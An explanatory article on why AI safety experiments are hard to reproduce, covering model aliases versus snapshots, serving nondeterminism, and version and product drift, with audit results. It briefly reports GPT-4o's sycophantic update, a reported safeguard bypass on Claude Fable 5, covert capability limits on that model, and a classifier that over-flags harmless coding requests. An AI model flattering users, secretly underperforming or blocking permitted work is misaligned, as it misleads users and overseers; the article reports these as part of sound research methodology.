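# Reproducibility of AI safety experiments across model releases

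## Model names, snapshots and aliases in safety experiments

An AI safety experiment measures how an AI model behaves in situations where bad behaviour could do harm. A researcher might count how often a model refuses to help with a poisoning, or how often it breaks an instruction while working alone on a long task. Other researchers can check the result only if they have access to the same model, and often they don't. Companies release new models every few months, withdraw old ones, and keep adjusting the systems through which users reach a model between releases. Reproducing a result therefore depends on knowing exactly what the original researcher tested and being able to find it later, and most researchers can identify it only by a name.

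### The parts of a safety experiment

Suppose a researcher has written 500 harmful requests and wants to know what share of them a language model refuses. A program called a harness sends each request to the model, collects the answers and passes them to a scorer. The scorer can be a rule that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that", a human reader, or a second language model, called a judge model. The harness counts the scorer's labels and reports a refusal rate, say 93 per cent. Experiments on agents have the same parts, but the model receives a task and some tools, such as a command line on a test computer, and the scorer reads a log of its actions.

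The model is either hosted or downloaded. A hosted model runs on the computers of a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the harness sends requests to it over the internet. Each request contains a model identifier, the exact string that selects a model, for example `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`. To use a downloaded model, the researcher copies its files from a public repository and runs it on hardware they choose.

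Those files consist mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that turn an input into an output. Weights alone do not determine an answer. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) uses the word "configuration" for everything that may materially affect the behaviour under test. This includes the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text), tools, components that look up documents, safety filters, classifiers that screen for misuse, sampling settings, the serving software and the hardware. In the refusal experiment, if a classifier blocks a request before it reaches the model, the harness may count the block as a refusal by the model.

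A snapshot is a released version of a model whose weights the provider says it will not change. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a different snapshot later, so a researcher who requests the alias `gpt-4.1` gets whichever snapshot OpenAI has assigned to it that day. Providers also commonly return a model name, the served-model string, with each answer. It may differ from the requested name. For example, a request for `gpt-4.1` can return `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`. When the two differ, the returned string is the better evidence of which weights produced the answer, but it gives no information about the filters or the serving software.

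Programmers often use aliases. In *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025) ran an automatic code checker over 200 open-source systems that call language models. It found calls that did not fix the model version in 72 of the systems. These calls produced 2,472 of the checker's 6,337 warnings, which the researchers suggest is because programmers repeat an alias at every call once a project has adopted it. They checked 23 of these warnings by hand and confirmed 22. Because the sample consists of ordinary software, it does not show how common the habit is in safety research.

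### Resolution, stability and bound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis start from conventional software security, where a finding comes with an identifier for the exact software it covers. An audit of a device's built-in software, for instance, cites a hash, a short string computed from the contents of a file. If the file changes, the hash changes too. A later reader can therefore recompute the hash to check whether a given device runs the audited software, and so whether the audit applies to it.

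Their first definition describes how a name leads to a system. Let *I* be a set of identifiers and *S* the set of configurations that matter for some class of claims. A resolution is a mapping

*r* : *I* → *S* ∪ {⊥}

which takes each identifier *i* to a configuration *r*(*i*), or to the symbol ⊥ if the identifier leads nowhere. A model name that returns an error because the provider has withdrawn the model resolves to ⊥.

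The second definition adds the circumstances of use. A context *C* is a time window, a jurisdiction, a population of users, or some combination of them, and *r*(*i*; *c*) is the configuration that *i* leads to on one particular occasion *c* within it. The identifier has referential stability, written stable(*r*, *i*, *C*), if there is a single *s* in *S* ∪ {⊥} such that

*r*(*i*; *c*) = *s* for every *c* in *C*.

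An identifier is unstable if it leads to more than one materially different configuration across the context. Stability therefore depends on the identifier, the period and the users considered. A model name can be stable for an afternoon but not over a year, or within the United States but not across the United States and Europe if the provider runs different filters in Europe. Deciding whether a difference is material takes judgement and depends on the claim being tested. A hardware change that alters an occasional word in an answer may not matter to a claim about refusals, but may disprove a claim that a model gives identical output every time.

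With these two pieces Ristea and Mavroudis define when a claim has hold of its object. A claim φ about the system behind *i*, meant for use in context *C*, is bound if

stable(*r*, *i*, *C*) and *r*(*i*) ≠ ⊥.

Otherwise it is unbound. The second condition is needed because a name that resolves to nothing throughout the context still counts as stable, as its result never changes.

The sentence "model *i* refuses 93 per cent of harmful requests" contains two claims: that the configuration the researcher tested refused 93 per cent of the requests, and that people who use *i* in context *C* will reach that same configuration. Either can fail without the other. A bound claim can be false because the scoring was careless, and an unbound claim can be true of a system nobody can find any more. Stability is therefore necessary for a reusable finding but not sufficient. Suppose a second team repeats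 the test and gets 80 per cent. If the claim is bound, either the first result was wrong or the two methods differ. If it is unbound, the system may also have changed while keeping the same name, and the two percentages are not enough to distinguish that explanation from the others.

Git, the program that most software developers use to keep track of versions, has several kinds of names, some more stable than others. A commit is a saved state of a project, and Git identifies it by a hash of its contents. Changing the contents changes the hash, so a commit hash always identifies the same state. A tag is a label such as `v1.4.2` that a maintainer attaches to one commit, usually to mark a release. By convention a tag stays on that commit, but a maintainer can move or delete it. A branch, such as `main`, moves forward to each new commit by design. The claim "`main` passes the safety tests" therefore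 refers to the same code throughout an afternoon in which nobody adds a commit, but not throughout a month in which people add many. If the claim names a commit hash instead, it continues to refer to the same code for as long as somebody keeps a copy of the repository.

Hosted models fit this picture, except that ordinary model names have no counterpart to the commit hash. An alias behaves like a branch. A snapshot behaves like a tag, because it stays fixed through the provider's promise to keep it fixed. Outsiders cannot compute a hash of weights they do not have, and Ristea and Mavroudis object that a dated snapshot name gives others no way to verify later that the configuration behind it is unchanged. Reproducing an experiment on a hosted model therefore depends heavily on what the provider has actually promised.

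### The naming schemes in force

Most researchers who speak of pinning a model mean OpenAI's older scheme. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-4.1* lists the alias `gpt-4.1` beside the snapshot `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`. OpenAI writes there that developers can use a snapshot to lock in one version, which should then go on performing and behaving as before. This promise extends to behaviour, but it is vague because OpenAI doesn't name any component that will stay fixed.

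An alias does not always lead to the newest snapshot. OpenAI has returned a code called `system_fingerprint` with some answers, which it describes as identifying the backend configuration that served the request. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 Ristea and Mavroudis collected 11,600 of these codes for each of six model names. The alias `gpt-4o` shared 121 distinct codes with `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, or 94 per cent of all the codes they saw under that dated name. It shared none with `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, although that snapshot is three months younger. This agrees with OpenAI's own documentation, which had the alias leading to the August snapshot at the time. A reader who assumed that `gpt-4o` meant the latest GPT-4o would have been wrong. (The dated names returned dozens of different codes each, so a date does not hold the whole configuration still either.)

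OpenAI's more recent model names omit the date, although the company issued a dated one, `gpt-image-2-2026-04-21`, as late as April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists `gpt-5.6-sol` as the default snapshot of that model, which was released in July, and `gpt-5.6` as an alias that routes to it. Neither name has a date or anything else to show which one can be redirected to a different version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists `gpt-6-astra` as the model's only snapshot. OpenAI still makes the same promise about locking in a version, word for word. Even so, in September 2026 it repaired the image handling of `gpt-6-sol` and `gpt-6-luna` without changing their names, and its *Changelog* (2026) recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations.

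OpenAI calls `chat-latest` a snapshot but says in the same entries that the underlying model "will be regularly updated", so `chat-latest` is an alias under the definitions here. OpenAI announced updates to it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. Such aliases can change quickly. OpenAI released `gpt-5.3-chat-latest` on 3 March 2026 and pointed it at a newer model on 16 March. OpenAI's *Models* also lists Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, names for use by customers OpenAI has approved for cybersecurity work. It describes each as an alias for "models", in the plural, so a refusal rate for Daybreak Blue would not be a finding about any one model.

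Safety documents also use model names loosely. A system card, the report a developer publishes on a new model's training and safety tests, usually compares the new model's scores with those of older models. In the card for the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI notes that the scores of earlier models come from "recent snapshots of those models" and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. The same product name can therefore refer to different snapshots in two successive cards, and a reader who combines scores from both cards may be comparing three systems while believing there are two.

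Anthropic changed how it names Claude models with the 4.6 generation, as its *Model IDs and versioning* explains. Earlier models have a date in the identifier, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. Anthropic also accepts the shorter `claude-sonnet-4-5`, an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. From the 4.6 generation on, identifiers have no date. Each one, such as `claude-sonnet-4-6`, names a single fixed snapshot, and an updated model gets a new identifier. Anthropic calls it "a common misconception" that these dateless identifiers point to the newest version. Although `claude-sonnet-4-5` and `claude-sonnet-4-6` look alike, only the first can later refer to a different snapshot.

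Anthropic states the scope of its guarantee more precisely than OpenAI does. It says that it does not update "the weights or configuration" behind an existing identifier, but that the serving infrastructure can change, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic. A request router directs each incoming request to the machinery that will answer it, and sampling logic picks each next piece of text from the probabilities that the model computes. Such updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour, and Anthropic considers them the most likely explanation when a customer notices an unexpected change under a stable identifier. Anthropic uses "configuration" more narrowly than Ristea and Mavroudis, who include the classifiers, the routing and the sampling settings.

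Whether `claude-sonnet-4-6` is stable thus depends on what *S* includes. If *S* contains only weights, then stable(*r*, *i*, *C*) holds for the lifetime of the identifier, according to Anthropic. If *S* also contains the safety classifiers, Anthropic has made no such promise. Weights alone are probably enough for a study of how well a model does arithmetic, but a study of how often it refuses dangerous requests needs to include the classifiers in *S*, because they help produce the refusals.

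The same Claude model also has different names on different hosts. On Amazon Bedrock, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is `anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0`. Google Cloud puts an @ sign before the date, as in `claude-haiku-4-5@20251001`. Some newer models on Bedrock also take a prefix, as in `global.anthropic.claude-fable-5-2`. Two papers can therefore give different names for the same snapshot. A more serious problem is that the same snapshot may be configured differently on different hosts, because each has its own serving arrangements. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that a claim about one provider's deployment does not carry over to another's without independent evidence that the two are equivalent.

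Google's naming patterns reflect a model's status. A stable name such as `gemini-3.5-flash` leads to one specific model, and Google says that stable models "usually don't change", a much weaker commitment than Anthropic's. In early 2025 stable names still had a numerical suffix. Google Cloud's *model versions* lists `gemini-2.0-flash-001`, released that February, and the unsuffixed `gemini-2.5-pro`, released in June. Preview names may include a month, as in `gemini-2.5-flash-preview-09-2025`, and Google can deprecate the model behind one with two weeks' notice. It describes experimental models as not stable. A name like `gemini-flash-latest` is an alias that Google moves with every new release of that variant, and it may lead to a stable, preview or experimental model. Google emails a warning two weeks before each move, which helps customers who maintain software but not someone who reads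 a paper a year later. Mistral, a French developer, put the year and month in its version names in 2024, so `mistral-large-2411` was a version from that November, while `mistral-large-latest` was the alias.

Downloadable weights come closest to having an identifier as exact as a commit hash. Hugging Face, the main public site for model files, keeps each model in a Git repository, and a researcher can request a particular revision by its hash. Someone who gives only the repository's name gets the current state of its main branch. Mahmoudi and colleagues list Hugging Face and the local model runner Ollama among the platforms that offer both fixed versions and names that can later point to a different version.

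A revision is only part of the description, because whoever runs the weights chooses the other settings. One of the most consequential is quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and can change what the model outputs. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) give a usable example of such a description in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*. They compared several judge models for a system that turns questions into database queries, including the downloadable Qwen3.6-27B-Instruct. For that model, they put the revision hash in their released materials and report using no quantization, a single A100 graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, a limit of 4,096 tokens (word fragments) per answer, and version "0.6.x" of the serving program vLLM. The vLLM version is the only imprecise item, since the "x" covers several releases.

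### Two misreadings in recent papers

With so many naming schemes in use, careful researchers misread identifiers, sometimes trusting them too much and sometimes too little. Liu and colleagues were too suspicious. They used dated snapshots for their OpenAI judges but wrote that Anthropic and Google provide none, so judges from those two companies are "subject to silent model drift". Their Anthropic judge, `claude-opus-4-7`, agreed with human annotators at a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) on 234 cases, most of which the original judge had flagged as faulty. The paper presents this figure as valid only for the access dates.

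Anthropic lists `claude-opus-4-7` among its dateless identifiers, each of which names a fixed snapshot, so the weights behind Liu and colleagues' figure will not change while the identifier remains in service. Liu and colleagues wrongly inferred from the missing date that the identifier did not name a snapshot. They could correctly have given a milder warning that the sampling logic and classifiers around the weights can change, but that warning also applies to the OpenAI snapshots they treat as fixed. It applies as well to `gemini-2.5-flash`, which they used earlier in the pipeline, and for which Google promises only that stable models usually don't change.

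The weaker entries in the paper's list carry no warning about drift. For the original judge, `gpt-4o-mini`, the paper gives a dated snapshot for re-runs and notes that the production audit came before its experiments. It doesn't specify which snapshot issued the original verdicts, which produced the paper's most striking number, an agreement of only 0.04. The paper also writes `claude-sonnet-4.6` with a full stop, where Anthropic's identifier has a hyphen.

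In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that language models all give much the same answers to open-ended prompts. They collected 9,000 responses, 50 from each of 15 hosted models on each of 12 topics. Their appendix prints the exact string they sent for every model, which is good practice because it lets readers check the list. The list's heading wrongly calls the identifiers "pinned", when most of them are aliases.

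Anthropic identifies `claude-sonnet-4-5` by name as an alias, and its rule for models before the 4.6 generation makes three more of the Claude strings aliases. The documentation for GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 mini* both show a dated snapshot next to the short name. Ristea and Mavroudis queried a dated version of GPT-4o, and Liu and colleagues cite one of GPT-4o mini. The classification of `gpt-4.1-nano` as an alias is inferred from its two sister models.

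| Identifiers in the list | Status | What the provider undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| `claude-opus-4-6`, `claude-sonnet-4-6` | Snapshot | Fixed weights for the lifetime of the identifier |
| `claude-opus-4-5`, `claude-sonnet-4-5`, `claude-sonnet-4-0`, `claude-haiku-4-5` | Alias | Leads to the most recent dated snapshot of that version |
| `gpt-4.1`, `gpt-4.1-mini`, `gpt-4.1-nano`, `gpt-4o`, `gpt-4o-mini` | Alias | Consistency for the dated snapshots, none for the short names |
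| `gemini-2.5-flash` | Stable name | Usually does not change |
| `gemini-3.1-pro-preview`, `gemini-3-pro-preview`, `gemini-3-flash-preview` | Preview name | At least two weeks' notice of deprecation |

Of the fifteen model names, nine are aliases and only two have an explicit guarantee of fixed weights. The data may still be sound, since an alias was referentially stable during collection if it pointed to one snapshot throughout. But "pinned" also implies that a name will keep pointing to the same weights, and no provider has promised that for the aliases. Someone who repeats the study next year using `gpt-4o` may reach different weights, or no model at all. If the team had also printed the served-model strings, a reader could probably have identified the dated snapshot behind each alias.

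Wrongly describing a model as pinned is the more harmful of the two errors, because it gives readers no reason to check the provider's documentation. An unnecessary warning about drift leads readers to discount a sound result, but they can correct that mistake by consulting the documentation.

When Schaeffer and colleagues went back to test a slightly different wording of one prompt, requests for `claude-sonnet-4-0` and `gemini-3-pro-preview` returned "model not found" because the providers had since retired both models. They ran the comparison with thirteen models. In the notation above, two identifiers had gone from a configuration to ⊥ within a single study. With a dated identifier for Claude Sonnet 4.0, later readers would at least know which weights produced the responses, even though the model would still have been retired.

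## How behaviour changes under an unchanged model name

When a provider retires a model, requests for it return an error, so researchers know it is gone. Other changes are harder to notice because the old name keeps working. Suppose a team sends the same 500 harmful requests to the same identifier in March and again in September, and the refusal rate falls from 93 to 90 per cent. The drop may be run-to-run variation, because the model may answer a little differently each time. The provider may have changed how it serves the model, for example by adding a safety filter, or the identifier may now lead to a different model.

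*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) uses "version drift" for a change in how a model is served and "product drift" for a change in the model itself, including its retirement. In the notation of the previous section, run-to-run variation occurs while *r*(*i*; *c*) stays at a single configuration *s*, because *s* does not always give the same output. Version drift moves *r*(*i*; *c*) to another configuration with the same weights, while product drift moves it to one with different weights, or to ⊥ if the model is retired.

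The right response depends on the cause. If the cause is run-to-run variation, the team can repeat the test several times and average the results. If it is version drift, the March figure applies only to the period before the change. If it is product drift, the figure describes another model.

### Run-to-run variation at temperature 0

A language model writes one token at a time, and sampling software picks each one using the probabilities the model computes. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, so the same probabilities lead to the same picks. Identical requests can still get different answers at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, because neither setting controls the probabilities, which can differ slightly from one request to the next.

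The differences begin with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, September 2025) gives an example with three decimal digits, in which 1,230 plus 23.4 is stored as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because each addition can lose digits, the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers, whose true total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

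He and colleagues showed that, contrary to a common explanation, parallel hardware does not cause random variation when a language model answers. Results would vary at random if a graphics processor added up the partial results from its many cores in whatever order the cores finished, but it does not do this when running a language model. They repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result every time, and they explain that the other operations a model needs to produce text are just as repeatable.

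A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, and the size of the batch varies. In a large batch, each core can work out whole sums on its own. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then combine the parts, which changes the order of addition. The rounding in one user's request therefore depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

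To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave the downloadable model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Each later token depended on the text before it, so small differences could grow.

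Horace He and colleagues then rewrote the operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The rewritten operations are slower. In a test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the best of their versions. A researcher who runs downloaded weights can accept the slowdown, but someone who uses a hosted model cannot control the provider's software or see how busy the server is.

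With reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, rounding can affect the score as well as the wording. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied by up to 9 per cent and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens, depending on the batch size and the number and type of graphics processors, even when the software always chose the most probable token. On a hosted model, differences caused by batch size would be run-to-run variation, while those caused by a change of processors would be version drift, because the provider has changed the configuration, although the two would look alike from outside.

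At temperatures above 0, deliberate randomness adds to these effects. Suppose a model always refuses 430 of the 500 harmful requests and refuses each of the other 70 half the time. It will average 465 refusals, or 93 per cent, with a standard deviation of √(70 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 4.2 refusals. About one in nine pairs of runs would then differ by two percentage points or more, even if nothing had changed. A gap between March and September is evidence of drift only if it is clearly larger than the gaps between repeated runs on the same day. A team that ran the test only once in March has no such gaps to compare it with.

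### Product drift

Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave an early demonstration that hosted models change by putting the same questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023. According to Facchini, they found large differences in how each model handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code, and OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated either model. Facchini also describes the study as a comparison of two snapshots, which would make it a case of product drift. These differences do not show that all of the models' behaviour changed. A later study of 18 biases in managerial decisions, by a different team, found GPT-3.5's responses largely consistent between an early and a late version.

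The best-documented case concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, its consumer application. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the change to training that gave too much weight to short-term feedback, such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such an update alters the model's weights, so it counts as product drift even though users saw the name GPT-4o throughout.

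It was not the only such update. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch. A researcher who tested "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT could therefore have tested any of several models, depending on the date. Ristea and Mavroudis cite the episode as invalidating earlier evaluations of GPT-4o's persona and reasoning. That is a fair description of tests on ChatGPT, but OpenAI's statements about the ChatGPT version are not evidence that the dated snapshots available to programmers also changed.

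Google was more open about replacing a model behind a stable name. It released `gemini-3.7-flash` on 13 August 2026, and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives 2 September as the next version's release date. According to a changelog entry that Facchini cites, Google routed requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to `gemini-3.8-flash` from 8 October, eight weeks after the older model's release. The older name still works, but a refusal rate measured under it in September describes a model that requests under that name no longer reach.

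Facchini writes that Google disclosed the switch only in its changelog, and that the model's response gives no sign of it. The second claim needs checking, because Facchini's October test requested `gemini-3.8-flash` directly, so it included no rerouted requests. If Google returns the newer name as the served-model string, a researcher who logs that string would notice the switch.

### Version drift

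Providers usually publish dates for product drift, because customers have to plan for releases, redirects and retirements. They seldom publish dates for version drift. Facchini found a statement by OpenAI that its infrastructure configuration changes a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, but found no dates for the changes. Anthropic has published two unusually detailed accounts of how serving changes affected its models, one about faults and one about a deliberate change.

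Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three separate errors that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The errors were in the systems that run Claude on three kinds of chip and through several hosts, and none of them involved new weights.

One error, which began on 5 August, misrouted about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer input limit. A routine change on 29 August made this more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. For a harness that sends 500 separate requests, these rates mean about 4 and about 80 misrouted requests. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages usually went to the same one. An experiment on an agent, with dozens of messages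 in one conversation, could therefore have run almost entirely on the wrong servers.

The misrouting rate also varied by host, peaking at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004 per cent on Google Cloud. Two teams that tested the same snapshot on the same day through different hosts could have seen quite different rates of faulty answers.

Another error, which began on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the text, so some users who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

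The remaining error was in the step that narrows the choice to the most probable tokens before the software picks one. Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this step, and a fault in a compiler (the program that translates code into chip instructions) sometimes made the method discard the most probable token. This happened only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed the fault for Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it for some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. In December 2024, it had added a workaround for a related problem, in which its servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. Removing that workaround in late August 2025 exposed the compiler fault. A researcher who set the temperature to 0 therefore did not always get the most probable token, even apart from rounding.

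Anthropic's own evaluations did not reveal the faults. The company says one reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had encountered the problems. Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September, according to its status report *Model output quality* (2025). If the provider's tests missed faults of this size, an outside team's benchmark score from those weeks could easily look normal despite including some faulty answers.

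The deliberate change was to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government applied export controls to the model, after Amazon researchers reported a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. It restored access on 1 July with a new safety classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks over 99 per cent of attempts that use the reported technique. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Facchini cites Anthropic's documentation to show that the weights did not change, which makes this a case of version drift.

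The difference is large for a safety experiment. A team that measured how often Fable 5 helped with security tasks on 10 June would probably get a lower figure in July from the same weights. When the safeguards block a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A harness that doesn't check for the notice would record Opus 4.8's answer as Fable 5's, and the final score would mix results from two models. Fable 5 also differs from Claude Mythos 5 mainly in its safeguards. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model but fewer restrictions, and Anthropic released it only to selected organisations.

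The model's behaviour may have changed even during the three days before the suspension. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported on 10 June that Anthropic had reversed a policy that secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research. A test of research skills under that policy could have given a low score because of the limits, and the researchers would have had no way to know the cause.

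### The system_fingerprint survey

OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` code seems to offer a way to notice version drift, and OpenAI has advised developers to treat a change in it as a sign that the system has changed. To test how stable the code is, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt to each of six model names in blocks of 100 requests, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed, from one account in the United States. They collected 69,600 codes over two months in the spring of 2026. They kept everything on their side constant, so any variation in the code came from OpenAI's side.

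| Requested name | Distinct codes | Share of the most common code |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 37 | 18.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 77 | 14.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 129 | 10.2% |
| `gpt-4o` | 137 | 10.4% |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 163 | 8.4% |
| `gpt-4.1` | 223 | 7.2% |

Even the most stable model name, a dated snapshot from May 2024, returned 37 codes. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the code cannot serve as a stable reference. They observed that codes rotate, with several in use during the same period, and drift, with new ones appearing over time. OpenAI describes its configuration as changing a few times a year, yet one dated name returned 163 codes in two months. Rotation may explain this difference, since servers running side by side may have different codes.

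A changed code does not show that behaviour changed. OpenAI has not published what the code covers, and two codes could stand for different server software or hardware that produces the same answers, or answers that differ only because of rounding. The survey counted codes and did not compare the accompanying answers. Instability in Ristea and Mavroudis's sense requires a *material* difference between configurations, which a count of codes cannot establish. They accept this later in their paper, where they treat the variation as noise that a method for detecting changed models would have to tolerate.

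An unchanged code also does not show that behaviour stayed the same. It is not known which parts of the system the code covers, so a new safety filter could be added in front of the model without changing the code. OpenAI has also deprecated the field that holds the code and left it out of its newer API, so many current experiments will not have it. Researchers therefore have to test the model's behaviour directly to find out whether it changed.

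### Facchini's three-wave audit

Facchini, at the Technical University of Munich, ran the same test on hosted models three times in thirteen months. The test is a fairness audit, but its design would suit a safety experiment equally well. In each request, Facchini asks a model to act as a venture capitalist, gives it a short pitch for a start-up, and asks whether it would invest and how many euros. The comparisons described here all use the same pitch, for a language-learning tool, and change only the founder.

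The founder's name signals one of two genders and one of six origins. Each combination has three names, for a total of 36. The founder attended either an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Pairing every name with every university gives 216 profiles. Facchini sent each profile 25 times, so one run of a model takes 5,400 requests.

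The waves on 14 September 2025, 14 September 2026 and 18–19 October 2026 totalled 248,400 requests. Facchini chose the advantage of an elite education as the main measure because it is large and appears in every model, so a change in it should stand out from run-to-run variation. The paper does not claim that this advantage is unfair.

Study 1 is about version drift. Of the four models in the first wave, only `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` was still available in the same way a year later. Facchini saved the complete prompts each time, and the two files are byte-identical, so prompt wording cannot explain a change in the answers. The temperature was 0.7 in both waves.

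Facchini expresses each effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.2 conventionally counts as small and 0.5 as medium. In the first wave, founders from elite universities received €16,950 more on average than the others (*d* = 0.47). A year later the gap was €12,966 (*d* = 0.37). The table gives all nine effects, with the October replicate in the last column. The p-values are for the change over the year, after a Holm correction, which raises them to allow for nine tests.

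| Comparison | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | p, by request | p, by name | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite v. other university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.029 | 0.585 | 0.38 |
| Female v. male | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.357 | 1.000 | 0.18 |
| French v. White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | <0.001 | 0.131 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese v. White American | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.094 | 0.790 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish v. White American | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.247 | 1.000 | 0.11 |
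| Latinx v. White American | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.294 | 1.000 | −0.10 |
| Roma v. White American | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.357 | 1.000 | 0.15 |
| Chinese v. US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | 0.006 | 0.312 | −0.03 |
| British v. US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | 0.049 | 0.609 | −0.05 |

In the main result, a joint test of whether all nine effects stayed the same gives *F*(9, 35) = 3.29 and p = 0.005, so the overall pattern very probably changed. It is much less clear which effects changed. Four changes, including the fall in the elite effect, are significant when Facchini treats each request as a separate observation, but none of the nine is significant after correction when the 36 names are the observations.

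A name-level test checks whether the change would also appear with other founders' names, and 36 names are few for that purpose. The request-level results are arguably more relevant to the narrower question of whether the same prompts still get the same answers under that identifier. However, they treat the 5,400 requests as independent, although all of them were sent in one run and could have been affected by the same unusual server conditions that day.

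The October replicate gives some idea of how much the same model varies between runs. In those five weeks the elite effect moved only from 0.37 to 0.38. The elite, French, Han Chinese and British-university effects changed at least four times as much over the year as over the five weeks. The female, Latinx and Kurdish effects changed by similar amounts over both periods, so ordinary variation could account for their changes over the year. These ratios are rough, since each depends on a single replicate and some have a denominator close to zero.

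The nine effects also overlap. All five origin effects fell, but all five use the same six White American names as the comparison group. If the model had given somewhat higher figures for those six names alone, every origin effect would have fallen with no change for any other group. The drop in the elite effect came mostly from the gap between Harvard and Utah, which shrank from €29,269 to €17,629. The gaps for the British and Chinese universities barely changed, although Facchini labels this breakdown exploratory.

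The biggest gap in the evidence is in the first wave, for which Facchini's software did not store the served-model string. Billing records confirm the other three models of that wave, but OpenAI's usage history no longer reaches back to September 2025. The only evidence that `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` produced those answers is that the program requested it. Even with a complete log, nobody could tell from the outputs alone whether OpenAI had changed how it served the model or quietly substituted other weights. Facchini therefore claims only that the outputs returned under the identifier changed, and offers version drift as an interpretation. Facchini also formed the hypothesis after collecting both waves, and so presents the study as a check on whether the data fit the theory of expiring audit evidence, discussed in a later section.

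### The five-week replicates

Facchini ran five models in both September and October 2026, using the same identifiers, code and settings. Every request in these runs has a recorded served-model string, which always matches the requested name.

| Identifier | Elite effect, 14 Sept | Elite effect, 18 Oct | Change in the gap | Corrected p, by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 0.37 | 0.38 | +€693 | 1.00 |
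| `mistral-large-2512` | 0.51 | 0.57 | +€3,762 | 0.21 |
| `deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813` | 0.77 | 0.84 | +€5,756 | 1.00 |
| `gpt-5.6-sol` | 0.34 | 0.17 | −€12,964 | 0.50 |
| `claude-fable-5-1` | 0.71 | 0.88 | +€34,421 | 0.009 |

Three of the models were stable. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, although Ristea and Mavroudis had counted 163 configuration codes for the same identifier that spring. The two measurements cover different periods, but the contrast suggests that many of the differences behind those codes have little effect on answers like these.

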